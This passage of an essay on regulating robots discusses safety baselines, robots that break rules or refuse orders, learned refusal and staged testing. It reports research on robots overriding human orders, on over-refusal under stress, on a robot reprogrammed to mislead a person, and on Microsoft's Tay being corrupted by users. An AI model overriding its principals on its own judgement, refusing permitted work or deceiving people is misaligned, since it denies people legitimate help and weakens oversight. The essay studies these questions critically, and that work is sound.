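The wording of the limit also affects how much added risk is allowed. PACTS (2024), a British road safety body, reported that the government planned a principle to ensure that automated vehicles do "not adversely impact vulnerable road users". Under the 2026 draft, cars need only avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Doubling pedestrian injuries would surely count as disproportionate, but an increase from 20 to 22 might not, even though it would still be an adverse impact.

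### A good record does not excuse recklessness

Suppose that a driverless car is much safer overall than human drivers but passes stopped school buses at full speed. If a person did this, the police would charge them, and ten years without an accident would be no defence. Koopman thinks a driverless car should have to avoid driving that would be negligent in a person, even if it is safer on average.

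There is some reason to be stricter with the car than with a human driver. A person who speeds past a school bus may have had a momentary lapse, but a locked car and its copies will tend to repeat the same mistake. If the maker knows this and leaves the cars running, it is choosing to expose children to a danger it could remove.

The obvious reply is to add a minimum standard of careful conduct, roughly as the British draft does with its list of behaviours. This is a larger concession than a limit for each group, because a car can now fail even if everyone is safer with it than without it. It also brings back the problem with guarantees, because few learning robots will ever qualify if one act below the standard is enough to exclude them permanently.

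A more workable minimum standard would require the maker to restrict or withdraw the cars when a pattern of reckless driving appears, until it has corrected the fault. The number of extra injuries caused by withdrawing the cars depends on how safe they are compared with human drivers. If people cause 100 injuries a year and robots cause 90, replacing the robots with people for a month leads to about one extra injury. If the robots cause only 15, it leads to about seven, and it would be better to keep them running but bar them from school routes.

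Some conduct is unacceptable even if it improves average outcomes. The Ethics Commission considers what would happen if care robots that lay out patients' medication forced patients to take it. Patients might miss fewer doses with such a robot than with any nurse, but the commission rejects it because patients must keep the right to decide.

### The average driver, the sober driver and the expert

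Whether a robot is better than people depends on which people it is compared with. In an invented example, people drive 100 million kilometres and cause 100 injuries. Drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover 10 million of those kilometres and cause 40 of the injuries. Everyone else causes 60 injuries in 90 million kilometres, or about 67 per 100 million. A robot that causes 90 injuries per 100 million kilometres would be 10% safer than the average driver but about 35% more dangerous than an attentive one.

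How much harm a robot prevents or causes depends on who would have driven instead. The same robot can prevent injuries when it drives home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk, and add to them when it replaces a sober taxi driver. The average driver is a reasonable baseline only when robots take over a typical mix of journeys. *Methode zur Bewertung der Risikobilanz autonomer Fahrzeuge aus Kundensicht* (Potdevin and Nowotka, 2021) uses average human driving in a method for assessing the risk balance of autonomous vehicles in Germany, designed for vehicle owners and licensing bodies. Someone licensing a taxi fleet might want a stricter baseline.

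The law can reasonably require robots to drive better than the average human driver. That average includes drunk drivers, whom the law already punishes, and it seems odd to let a manufacturer benefit from their crimes. Supporters of permitting the robots can reply that deaths caused by drunk drivers matter as much as any others, and that refusing a robot because it is worse than a sober driver leaves the drunk driver on the road. This is a good argument if the robot would replace the drunk driver. If it would not, the state can prevent more deaths by stopping drunk drivers than by permitting mediocre robots.

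The Law Commissions, which advise the UK government on legal reform, consulted on three possible safety standards for self-driving cars: the average driver, the competent and careful driver, and a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. Respondents agreed only that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general. The government's draft rejects the average-driver standard because the average includes impaired and distracted people. It also requires any human data used for comparison to represent drivers who follow traffic rules. This makes it hard to defend robots on the grounds that they speed less often than people do, because the people in the comparison do not speed.

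An expert driver would be a higher standard still. The consultation *Automated vehicles* reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. It also reports that one company compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets tired or distracted. The British government decided against requiring more than careful and competent driving, partly because nobody has defined a measurable higher standard and partly because it would delay cars that could save lives. The harm from delay depends on how safe the available cars are. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, already reports far fewer serious injuries than human drivers cause, so an expert standard might delay its cars less than its competitors'.

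### Where nobody has counted human mistakes

Police and insurers record car crashes, but no one keeps comparable records of how often people scald a child while carrying soup or leave a knife within reach. A maker of household robots therefore has no human error rate to compare its robots against.

One solution is to first pay human helpers to do the same chores in the same kinds of homes and count what goes wrong. Serious injuries would be too rare for this to work well. If helpers cause one serious injury every 100,000 hours, researchers who ran a trial for 20 hours a week in each of 100 homes would see about one a year. They could instead count frequent violations, such as knives left out, but they would then have to show how these relate to injuries.

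Comparing robots with people can be informative even without exact figures. People hardly ever injure anyone while folding laundry, so a strong robot that folds laundry has to be almost harmless to match them, and people would lose time rather than lives if it were banned. But if a frail man needs help getting out of bed at three in the morning and no carer would come, he may get up alone and fall. A robot could make him safer even if it is clumsier than a trained carer.

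Comparing robots with people is less useful when a robot introduces a danger that would not exist with a human helper or with no helper at all, such as a heavy machine toppling onto a sleeping child. Regulators cannot use a reduction in spills and burns to decide how much of that danger to accept. They have to set a separate limit and justify it without a comparable figure for humans.

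## The case for robots that may break a rule or refuse an order for good reason

Regulators who demand guaranteed compliance, or who compare robots' violations with people's, normally count each broken rule against the robot. Supporters of justified rule-breaking think a violation should sometimes count in the robot's favor, as when it breaks a rule against noise to sound an alarm for a patient who has stopped breathing. They add that a robot that obeys every order will eventually carry out a terrible one.

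### Why following a rule can be wrong

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains why rules can fail to serve their purpose. People adopt a rule for a purpose but have to write it in general terms. A restaurant might ban dogs so that its customers can eat in peace. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a man who shouts into his phone. Almost every rule short enough to be useful has both faults.

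The ward's rule about asking the chief physician before taking pain medication presumably exists to prevent dangerous doses. It is over-inclusive when a patient is in agony, the dose is already on the chart and the physician is not answering. It is under-inclusive when the robot fetches a sedative that is dangerous in combination with morphine, because the rule covers only pain medication. Only over-inclusion gives the robot a reason to break the rule, since the robot can ask about the sedative too without breaking it. Rules can also conflict, in which case the robot has to break one of them whatever it does.

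Schauer did not conclude that people should drop a rule whenever it seems to defeat its purpose. Someone who keeps a rule only when they would have done the same anyway is not following it. Rules are most useful when the people applying them would often misjudge the exceptions. An experienced nurse may do better by using her judgement than by sticking to the rule, but the opposite may be true of a temporary worker on his first night. Whether a robot should make exceptions therefore depends on how good its judgement is.

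### When the norm itself is bad

Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, criticise the assumption that a robot behaves well if it follows social norms. They list seven ways in which it may not:

- Norm biases: the robot follows the norms of the group that wrote its list and offends everyone else.
- Paternalism: the robot holds users to norms that somebody else chose for their own good, for example by ignoring commands that contain swear words.
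- Tyranny of the majority: if users vote on the norms, 51% of them can impose a norm on the other 49%.
- Pluralistic ignorance: people keep up a norm that many of them privately dislike, because each believes that the others support it.
- Paths of least resistance: people go on following a norm they have rejected because changing takes effort. Staff who believe in equality may still choose a male voice for the robot that gives instructions.
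- Outdated norms: the robot keeps a norm that the community has dropped.
- Robot-induced norm change: people adapt to the robot and lose norms that they valued. For example, some users of voice assistants start giving curt commands to other people.

Their example of norm bias is a receptionist robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces, which they say would offend women who wear a hijab. A hijab leaves the face uncovered, so the example only works for a veil such as the niqab. It still shows that a robot can exclude people while complying perfectly with its list, even if the people who wrote the list did not intend to exclude anyone.

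Pluralistic ignorance is harder to correct. Coggins and Steinert cite research on American students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking but joined in because they thought their friends approved. A robot that learned the norms of a campus by watching would conclude that students demand heavy drinking of one another. If it acted on this, it would give students who disliked the drinking another reason to think they were alone. Malle and colleagues define a norm by demand and prevalence, not by whether people privately want it, so a robot could measure both correctly and still learn a norm that most people would like to drop.

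Outdated norms cause trouble for learning robots as well as locked ones. In early 2020, Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks, and a locked robot would have kept offering its hand. A learning robot has to work out whether the first person who refuses a handshake is being rude or starting a new custom. It helps preserve the old norm if it adapts too slowly and copies someone's bad manners if it adapts too quickly. Training a robot on children's stories, as some researchers have proposed, may also teach it the norms of twenty years ago.

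These are good reasons to change a robot's norms, but weaker reasons to let it break them on its own initiative. A robot cannot learn that students dislike drinking by watching them, so someone has to ask them in private. The remedies that Coggins and Steinert suggest also mostly rely on people: focus groups, design with users and minorities, and regular retraining. They do not want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. Most of their examples also concern manners, where a mistake does less damage than it would with a drug cupboard.

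### Five checks before obeying

Orders can be harmful even when the person giving them means well. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* (2017), by the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, describes a distracted owner who tells a household robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that the robot is still at the stove. The robot pours the oil onto the hot stovetop and starts a fire. In another of their examples, a prankster in a park orders a care robot to buy him a pizza, and the robot leaves the elderly woman it was looking after asleep on a bench. An article in The Conversation describes a nastier case, in which someone tells a kitchen robot standing behind a chef to lift a knife and walk forward.

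Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, programmed a small humanoid robot to consider such orders before accepting them. They list five conditions that an order should meet:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do it.
2. Capacity: the robot is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: the robot can do it now.
4. Social role: the robot's role obliges it to do this for this person.
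5. Permissibility: doing it violates no normative principle.

They combine the last two in a rule of logic,

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

which means that robot α adopts goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone. An obligation arises when a superior wants φ, unless the designers have reserved φ for an administrator. A permission to leave φ undone arises when φ is unsafe, meaning that it might harm someone, including the robot itself.

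The prankster in the park is not the care robot's superior, so the robot has no obligation to follow his order. The robot can refuse its owner's order to pour oil on a hot stove because doing so is unsafe. A hospital could give only the chief physician the authority to order a robot to fetch morphine without permission. The robot would then have no obligation to follow such an order from a nurse, and would refuse it without having to work out whether the dose was dangerous.

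In the demonstration, the robot stood near the edge of a table and a person told it to walk forward. It accepted the goal, switched on its sonar, and replied that it could not go because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored the fact that there was no support, so it rejected the goal before trying and said that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. Briggs and Scheutz had written the safety rule to allow exceptions, and the robot treated the promise as one. It walked off the table and the person caught it.

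The robot could not tell whether the promise was sincere. Briggs and Scheutz call it credulous and note that a malicious person could have tricked it into a damaging fall. The robot also learned nothing, because they wrote its rules by hand. A robot with these checks would refuse to pour the oil only if someone had written a rule about hot stoves. Designers who want a robot to recognise dangers they did not list will probably have to let it learn them, and then it will sometimes get them wrong.

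### Breaking a rule for the sake of its purpose

In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that artificial agents should work out exceptions to norms for themselves. Designers usually either make forbidden actions unavailable or give the agent rules to follow. Bench-Capon and Modgil think both approaches fail in unexpected situations, where the agent may need to violate a norm. They want the agent to reason about the values the norm serves.

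In their method, designers model the world as a set of states. The combined actions of everyone present determine the move from one state to the next, and designers label each move with the values it promotes or demotes. On the ward, sounding the alarm promotes life and demotes rest, which gives the robot one argument for the alarm and one against. An objection defeats an argument only if its value ranks at least as high as the argument's. A robot that ranks life above rest will therefore sound the alarm.

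The robot can use the same reasoning to choose how to break the rule. If a short call over the intercom brings help as fast as a siren, the call is better because it wakes fewer patients. If a nurse is already at the bedside, neither would help, and the robot should stay quiet.

An advantage of this method is that the robot can report which argument decided its choice. But its choices will be no better than its values and their ranking. If a hospital ranked speed above safety, the robot would act without the physician's permission and could report that ranking as its reason. A plain ranking also leaves out probability. If life always outranks rest, the slightest chance that a snoring patient is choking would justify waking the ward every night. Designers would have to add an estimate of how likely each outcome is, which a robot on a ward would probably have to learn.

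### Which refusals a user may override

A robot that can refuse will sometimes refuse wrongly. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, therefore want people to have the last word in some cases, though not in all. Their robot would check in turn whether an order is feasible, safe, compatible with legal, ethical and social norms, and efficient given its other responsibilities. If the order fails a check, the robot refuses and gives its reason. The user may then try to override the refusal, and the robot deliberates again. Their paper sets out which refusals should give way:

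| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The rows on safety mostly follow the familiar principle that people may accept risks for themselves but not for others. A worker standing near an industrial robot has not agreed to the danger, so the operator cannot agree to it for him.

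However, the paper is inconsistent about dangers to the user. The table allows an override, but the discussion of examples denies one to a blind person who tells a robot guide dog to cross the road while a driver is running a red light. The natural way to reconcile the two is to let users accept only dangers they know about, since the blind person does not know about the car. It also matters who counts as the user. Slavkovik and colleagues treat a surgeon who insists on a risky operation as accepting a risk to herself, but the patient is the one who might die.

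Overrides also help only if people insist when the robot is wrong, and they may not. In another experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, described in Scientific American, people had to order a robot to knock down three towers of cans, one of which it claimed to have built itself. When it obeyed without complaint, everyone had it knock that tower down. When it protested and finally made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing, even though the robot had no good reason to object. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters. A robot whose refusals were too persuasive would weaken the override.

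### Illegal orders

The most disputed row of the table lets a user override a machine's refusal to break the law. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, and conclude that a person should be able to make a machine violate a norm as long as they understand what will happen and accept liability for it. In one of their examples, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn, and a passenger who has to get to a hospital forces it to turn.

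Supporters of law-following AI would not allow this, because they want designers to build in the refusal rather than rely on penalties afterwards. The article in The Conversation likewise holds that robots should, in general, never perform illegal actions. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs agrees with an interviewer who compares robots to soldiers, who must follow orders but also use their judgement about illegal ones. The comparison favours refusal, because a soldier should not shoot a prisoner even if the officer offers to take the blame.

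The two sides may not disagree about the taxi. Prakken's example of the driver who runs a red light while carrying a wounded passenger shows that the law sometimes permits breaking a rule when necessary. If the U-turn falls under such an exception, it is lawful, and a law-following robot could make it without an override.

They do disagree about orders with no legal excuse. In another example, a passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street to save time. There is little reason to stop him if he accepts liability, the police can find him, and the worst likely outcome is a fine. But the same row would let a user override a robot's refusal to send phishing emails, which Slavkovik and colleagues themselves describe as immoral. The victims of the fraud never agreed to it, and the sender may be impossible to trace. Slavkovik and colleagues do not let users physically endanger bystanders,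 so it is hard to see why they should let users defraud strangers. Overrides are easier to defend for minor offences that put nobody else at risk.

### Learning when to refuse

Checking every order would slow a robot down, so Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three designs that check only some. A deliberately non-compliant machine refuses everything in a fixed set, such as any task that needs private information. A predictably non-compliant machine runs the checks when an order crosses some threshold, for example because it interrupts another task or the battery is low. In learnt non-compliance, the machine checks randomly chosen orders and looks for patterns in the contexts, tasks and users that call for refusal. It uses these patterns to build its own set of orders to refuse, whereas designers write that set for a deliberately non-compliant machine.

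A robot that learns when not to comply could pick up dangers that no designer listed, but random checking would teach it about rare ones slowly. Suppose one order in 10,000 is dangerous and the robot checks one order in ten (both figures are invented). Out of 100,000 orders, about ten will be dangerous, and the robot will check about one of these and carry out the other nine. If the one it checks comes from a night nurse, it might learn to distrust all night nurses. Slavkovik and colleagues propose the design in a position paper and have not built it.

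*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) tests another form of learned refusal in a simulation. A simulated person gives orders, some of them risky, and the robot receives an imprecise estimate of the risk along with the person's mood and level of trust. It can obey, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai trained four versions of a common learning algorithm with four types of person, then tested these versions with three unfamiliar types and with disturbances such as poorer risk estimates.

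| Range across the four versions | Familiar conditions | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky orders that the robot obeyed and that led to harm | 1.3–1.9% | 8.3–11.4% |
| Refusals per episode | 14–17 | 26–31 |
| Simulated trust (0 to 1) | 0.94–0.99 | 0.46–0.58 |

A robot that always obeyed caused harm with 70% of risky orders, and one that refused above a fixed level of estimated risk did so with 26%. Learned refusal was therefore a large improvement in familiar conditions. Under stress, harm became about six times as common, even though the robots refused far more often. Part of this increase may come from the test itself, because some disturbances made risky orders more likely to cause harm. But the measure leaves out dangerous orders that the robots obeyed without causing harm, so it understates how often they misjudged an order.

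One version had a filter that stopped the robot from obeying when the risk was high. According to the paper's abstract, this eliminates unsafe compliance, but the harm rates for that version were 1.3% and 8.3%. The harm probably occurred because the filter can use only the robot's estimate of the risk, which is sometimes wrong.

When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed the options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative, harm in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. They also had 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, read short descriptions of robots receiving risky requests. On a scale of 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.8 for a robot that obeyed and just over 6 for one that refused politely. But all ten requests were clearly dangerous, so the ratings do not show how people would feel about a robot that refused a sensible one.

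### When disobedience helps the person giving orders

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that an obedient robot is usually not the most helpful one. In their model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot wants the same outcome as she does but has to infer her preferences from her orders. The reward from an action a in a situation s is θᵀφ(s, a), where φ lists the features of the action, such as its speed and its risk, and θ states how much the person cares about each. She is "noisily rational", which means that she gives order a with a probability proportional to

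exp(Q(s, a; θ)/β)

where Q is the value of the action to her. When β is close to zero she nearly always gives the best order, and when it is very large she orders at random. Milli and colleagues define the robot's autonomy advantage as

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)]

or how much better it does, on average, than by simply obeying. The best possible robot averages over everything that θ might be, given the orders so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its advantage is never negative. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, its rate of obedience approaches the share of her orders that are in fact the best available. A more erratic person has more to gain from such a robot in the end, but the robot takes longer to understand her.

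Suppose a nurse gives the best order 90% of the time and each poor order loses 10 points. A robot that understands her perfectly will overrule only the poor orders and gain an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1 point per order. If it also overrules a fifth of her good orders, losing 10 points each time, it loses an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 points per order. This is more than it gains, so she would be better off with a robot that just obeyed.

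Milli and colleagues found in simulations that this can happen when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a robot may infer that a nurse cares only about speed because she has chosen the shortest route a hundred times. When she sends it the long way round to avoid an infectious patient, it treats the order as a mistake and goes past the patient's room. Including features she does not care about in the model is much less harmful. The robot becomes more obedient, because it can nearly always find some preference that would explain her order, and it still learns her actual preferences eventually.

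Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect when a robot's model lacks a feature. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. It then calculates how many of these orders it would have followed if each had been the only one it had ever received. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, a standard method of estimation, should follow almost any such first order. If the robot would have refused many of them, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, this test made robots with missing features more helpful without making the others less helpful. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now these robots should err on the side of obedience.

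The result supports disobedience only when it serves the person giving the orders. Other people's interests count in the model only as far as that person cares about them. If a thief made mistakes in ordering a robot to steal morphine, a robot that inferred his preferences would correct the mistakes and steal more than one that followed his instructions. To protect patients from him, the robot needs a reason to refuse that does not come from his preferences.

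### How easily a helpful robot becomes a harmful one

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, object that a robot able to work out what is good for people can also work out what is bad for them. They had two small humanoid robots play a guessing game with two buttons, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. One robot played a person who did not know which button was which. The other had this information, and about once a second it evaluated five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. For each, it predicted where both robots would end up and gave the outcome a score, q.

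Vanderelst and Winfield first programmed the robot to value outcomes by how good they were for the "person", and it pointed out the correct button whenever the person headed for the wrong one. When they changed a single line of code so that the robot valued outcomes by how good they were for itself, it took the reward first. When they made it prefer outcomes that were worse for the person, it directed the person to the wrong button. They conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that robots need regulation backed by law.

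In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield describes three ways this could happen outside the laboratory. A manufacturer could design a robot to exploit its customers, an owner or technician could choose bad settings, or hackers could change the ethical rules of a whole fleet. He had thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but now seriously doubts that it is wise to build ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars.

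The experiment shows that someone with access to the code can easily reverse a robot's behaviour, but not how likely this is. A fully obedient robot can be made to do harm without any change to its code, because an order is enough. Everyone on a ward can give orders and very few people can rewrite the software, but one person who does rewrite it might corrupt every copy at once. A hospital that wants robots to refuse harmful orders therefore has to protect their software better than it would otherwise need to. Learned behaviour needs this protection too, because an attacker could reverse the reward of a robot that is still learning, much as Vanderelst and Winfield reversed the score.

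### Exceptions that the robot gets wrong

A robot that makes exceptions is also harder for other people to predict. A physician who relies on the robot to ask her first would have to predict when it will act without asking. Hospitals could reduce this problem by writing down the exceptions. For example, they might let the robot take one prescribed dose if the patient reports severe pain and the physician has not answered for ten minutes. But a thief who knew this rule could lie in a bed, complain of pain and have a friend keep the physician on the phone. Briggs and Scheutz warn in Scientific American of a similar danger in factories, where a disgruntled employee who understands a robot's limits might trick it into causing havoc.

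A robot that learns from recordings of nurses when to break a rule may also learn the wrong exceptions. Nurses sometimes act without the physician's permission because a patient is in agony, and sometimes because they are in a hurry, and the recordings may not show the reason.

Even a robot with good judgement can make mostly bad exceptions if good ones are rare. Suppose that breaking the rule is right on 1 round in 1,000, that the robot recognises 90% of these cases, and that it wrongly sees an exception on 1% of ordinary rounds. The results for 100,000 rounds would be:

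| | Rounds | Robot breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the rule is right | 100 | 90 |
| Breaking the rule is wrong | 99,900 | 999 |

Only about 8% of the robot's violations would be justified. With 999 mistaken violations for every 90 justified ones, letting it make exceptions would reduce harm overall only if an average justified violation prevented at least 11 times as much harm as an average mistaken one caused.

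The alarm easily meets this condition, because a false alarm wakes some patients, while a missed one may lead to a death. Taking morphine without permission probably does not, because breaking the rule correctly relieves pain sooner, but breaking it by mistake could be fatal. Likewise, a robot that wrongly refuses to fetch a sandwich causes a short delay, but one that wrongly refuses to fetch adrenaline could kill someone. The case for letting a robot use its judgement is therefore strongest where its mistakes would do little harm.

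Better judgement would extend the list. If justified and mistaken violations mattered equally, the robot could misjudge at most about 0.09% of ordinary rounds instead of 1%. To measure how often it misjudges, someone has to watch it on thousands of ordinary rounds, when it has no good reason to break the rule, and count how often it does, because a hospital cannot work out the rate from the robot's design.

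## The case for confining learning robots until they have been tested

Supporters of confinement would start a robot that does medicine rounds where it can do little harm, such as on one ward with a nurse following it, and widen its range as evidence builds up. Hospitals can't count how often the robot wrongly skips a check until it does rounds, so it will never have a record if they keep it out until its record is good. Putting it on every ward at once would let its early mistakes harm patients everywhere.

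Supporters and opponents of new technologies reach a stalemate because both assume that society decides only once whether to introduce them, according to a research project described by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities. Confining learning robots until they have been tested replaces that single decision with several smaller ones, and a mistake in any of them is easier to reverse.

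### What nobody can know in advance

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, would like the user manual of a learning robot to guarantee how it will behave under normal conditions, but they doubt that makers can write one. They consider a demanding standard from the theory of machine learning, "probably approximately correct" learning. An algorithm meets it if, given enough random examples and a reasonable amount of computation, it satisfies

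Pr(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

for any ε and δ above zero, however small. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there would be at least a 95% chance that training produces a robot that gets the medication rule right on 99% of rounds or more.

Makers often cannot get this guarantee, because it requires conditions that real tasks may not meet, such as training examples without mistakes. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits how often the robot errs but not how serious its errors are.

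Makers usually test a trained system on examples they kept out of its training. Marino and Tamburrini point out that a good score is reassuring only if those examples represent what the robot will meet later, which is as hard to justify as any other inference from past to future. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, argue that any robot that learns from experience relies on background hypotheses of this kind, which are conjectures. For example, a robot that asks permission only because the physician always stood beside the drug cupboard relies on the conjecture that she will keep standing there. They call for research into how to understand, anticipate and cope with learning robots' harmful errors, and researchers need somewhere safe to do it.

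### Why the missing data stay missing

Pagallo argues that the law helps to keep people ignorant of the risks. Strict liability, which he says applies to most producers and users of robots, makes them pay for damage even when they did nothing wrong. Its economic purpose is to discourage dangerous activities. He thinks that for robots it creates a vicious circle:

1. The better strict liability works as a deterrent, the less makers test their robots, since they pay for every accident in a trial.
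2. Without trials, nobody learns how often robots cause accidents or what those accidents cost.
3. Without these figures, insurers cannot work out premiums, and lawmakers cannot design better rules on who should pay. Courts also struggle to decide what a careful maker should have foreseen.
4. The old rules therefore stay in force and go on discouraging trials.

The few existing accident figures do not help much in estimating the risk from learning robots. Pagallo cites 77 accidents involving robots in the UK in 2005, but nobody can calculate a risk from that number without knowing how many hours the robots worked. Most of the robots were also probably factory machines that did not learn.

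His solution is the special zone, a real public area where the authorities relax some legal rules so that people can try out robots. He takes the idea from Japan, which approved its first such zone in 2003. He also uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern conduct, and secondary rules, which govern how a legal system makes and changes primary rules. He argues that lawmakers do not yet know which primary rules robots need, so they should use secondary rules to set up places where they can find out.

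The first step of the circle is open to doubt. *Liability for Robots* (2021) proposes holding manufacturers strictly liable for accidents that nobody's negligence caused, partly because this would encourage them to research safer robots. A maker that expects to pay for every future accident has good reason to find faults early, preferably in a simulation or a closed laboratory. It has less reason to run public trials, because it pays for the accidents while its competitors may learn from the results for free. Suppose a trial would lead to €300,000 in claims, save the maker €200,000 in later claims and save its competitors €400,000 (invented figures). The maker will not run the trial, although it would leave everyone together €300,000 better off.

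The circle is therefore more of a problem for public trials than for testing in general. A rich company can break it even in public trials. Waymo built its record on American roads without a special zone that exempted it from liability. Insurers can also cover a risk they know little about, although they will charge more.

### Learning good conduct by trial and error

Pagallo wants the trials held in open, unstructured surroundings outside the laboratory, partly because of how he thinks robots come to behave well. He draws on the philosopher Keith Abney, who recommends virtue ethics for robots. Virtue ethics judges conduct by what makes a life or character good, rather than by rules or results. Abney applies it to a robot by asking whether the robot is functioning properly in its role. A surgical robot may be working properly when it cuts open someone's chest, while a bandsaw that does so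 is malfunctioning badly.

On this view, nobody can list in advance everything a good ward assistant does, so the robot has to learn it from particular situations, by trying things and finding out which were mistakes. Pagallo adds that robots of the same model will behave differently depending on how people train and treat them, so a robot's behaviour in the laboratory may be a poor predictor of its behaviour on a ward.

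Learning by trial and error works only if someone points out the errors. A supervisor does this for a student nurse, but a robot in a public square may learn whatever amuses passers-by. Pagallo accepts that shared values have less effect as robots deal with more people of more varied kinds, and that even virtuous robots therefore need rules. *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* is more critical of how roboticists now use trial and error, and calls for new kinds of experiment to investigate how robots will perform in unknown settings.

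Even without virtue ethics, there is a reason to test learning robots in open surroundings. A closed laboratory protects the public, but the robot meets only the situations its testers thought of. In a special zone it also meets situations nobody planned, though it can hurt people there. It therefore makes sense to test in the laboratory first and then in the zone.

### Conditions for a responsible experiment

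The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, reaches the same order by another route. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks from that experience. Introducing it is then an experiment on society, whether or not anyone describes it as one. He starts from a dilemma set out by David Collingridge in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know its effects. By the time they know the effects, they may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel's answer is to introduce it gradually and learn along the way, under sixteen conditions that he derives from four principles of medical ethics:

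| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility and no lock-in; no damage to society's resilience |
| Doing good | A reasonable expectation of social benefits; clear responsibilities |
| Respect for autonomy | Information for the people affected; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; a say in the experiment; freedom to withdraw |
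| Justice | Protection or particular benefits for vulnerable people; fair distribution of hazards and benefits; reversible harm or, failing that, compensation |

The first condition would keep the robot off the ward until its maker had learned what it reasonably could from simulations and laboratory tests. The condition about lock-in would stop a hospital from dismissing its night nurses when the trial begins, because without them the hospital could not send the robot back. Since patients are vulnerable, the hospital might start by having the robot make deliveries between storerooms.

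Van de Poel asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefits, because nobody can weigh benefits against risks that have not yet been measured. Almost any maker could meet that condition, so the protection comes mainly from containment, gradual scaling up and the power to stop. He also says that the conditions are not a checklist, and that a strong enough moral reason can override any of them. A regulator can use them to identify the issues to debate, but they don't specify how well a robot must perform before it moves to a larger trial.

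### A chatbot that learned from everyone

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn how people talk from Twitter users. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in real-time machine learning. Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Tay had no body, but it shows what can happen when a system that is still learning is released straight to a huge audience.

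Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a reporter for MIT Technology Review received an obscene reply after merely doubting that Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that software that learns from the public always has this kind of weakness. Developers may not foresee a particular failure, but they should expect some failure that they did not foresee. The paper makes four demands of them:

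- They should control the environment in which the software first learns.
- They should accept stronger regulation, including something like the review boards that approve research on human subjects.
- They should be open about what they do not know.
- They should do more testing and filtering than for other software, and wait longer before release.

Miller and colleagues conclude that developers should limit learning software's contact with the public until they have thoroughly tested it in a controlled environment. But Microsoft had tested its chatbot Tay a good deal. In a statement they quote, the company describes filters, stress tests and studies with diverse groups of users. After those studies, Microsoft apparently skipped a stage in which Tay could learn from a few people while staff watched, before it was opened to all of Twitter. Miller and colleagues say that proper monitoring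 in the first 24 hours would have kept the offensive messages from the public, and that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded.

A small trial might have missed the problem, since pranksters have less reason to corrupt a chatbot that hardly anyone reads. Testers would have had to try to corrupt it themselves. The lesson also applies mainly to robots that are still learning, although users may find ways to exploit the habits of a robot that has stopped.

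### Why a body calls for stronger evidence

Microsoft could stop the harm from its chatbot Tay from growing by taking it offline, but a robot that is switched off while lifting a patient may drop him. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, argues that people who assess robots as just another use of AI tend to look for the wrong evidence. Recommendation software that fails typically misinforms people or treats them unfairly, while a robot that fails can injure someone immediately.

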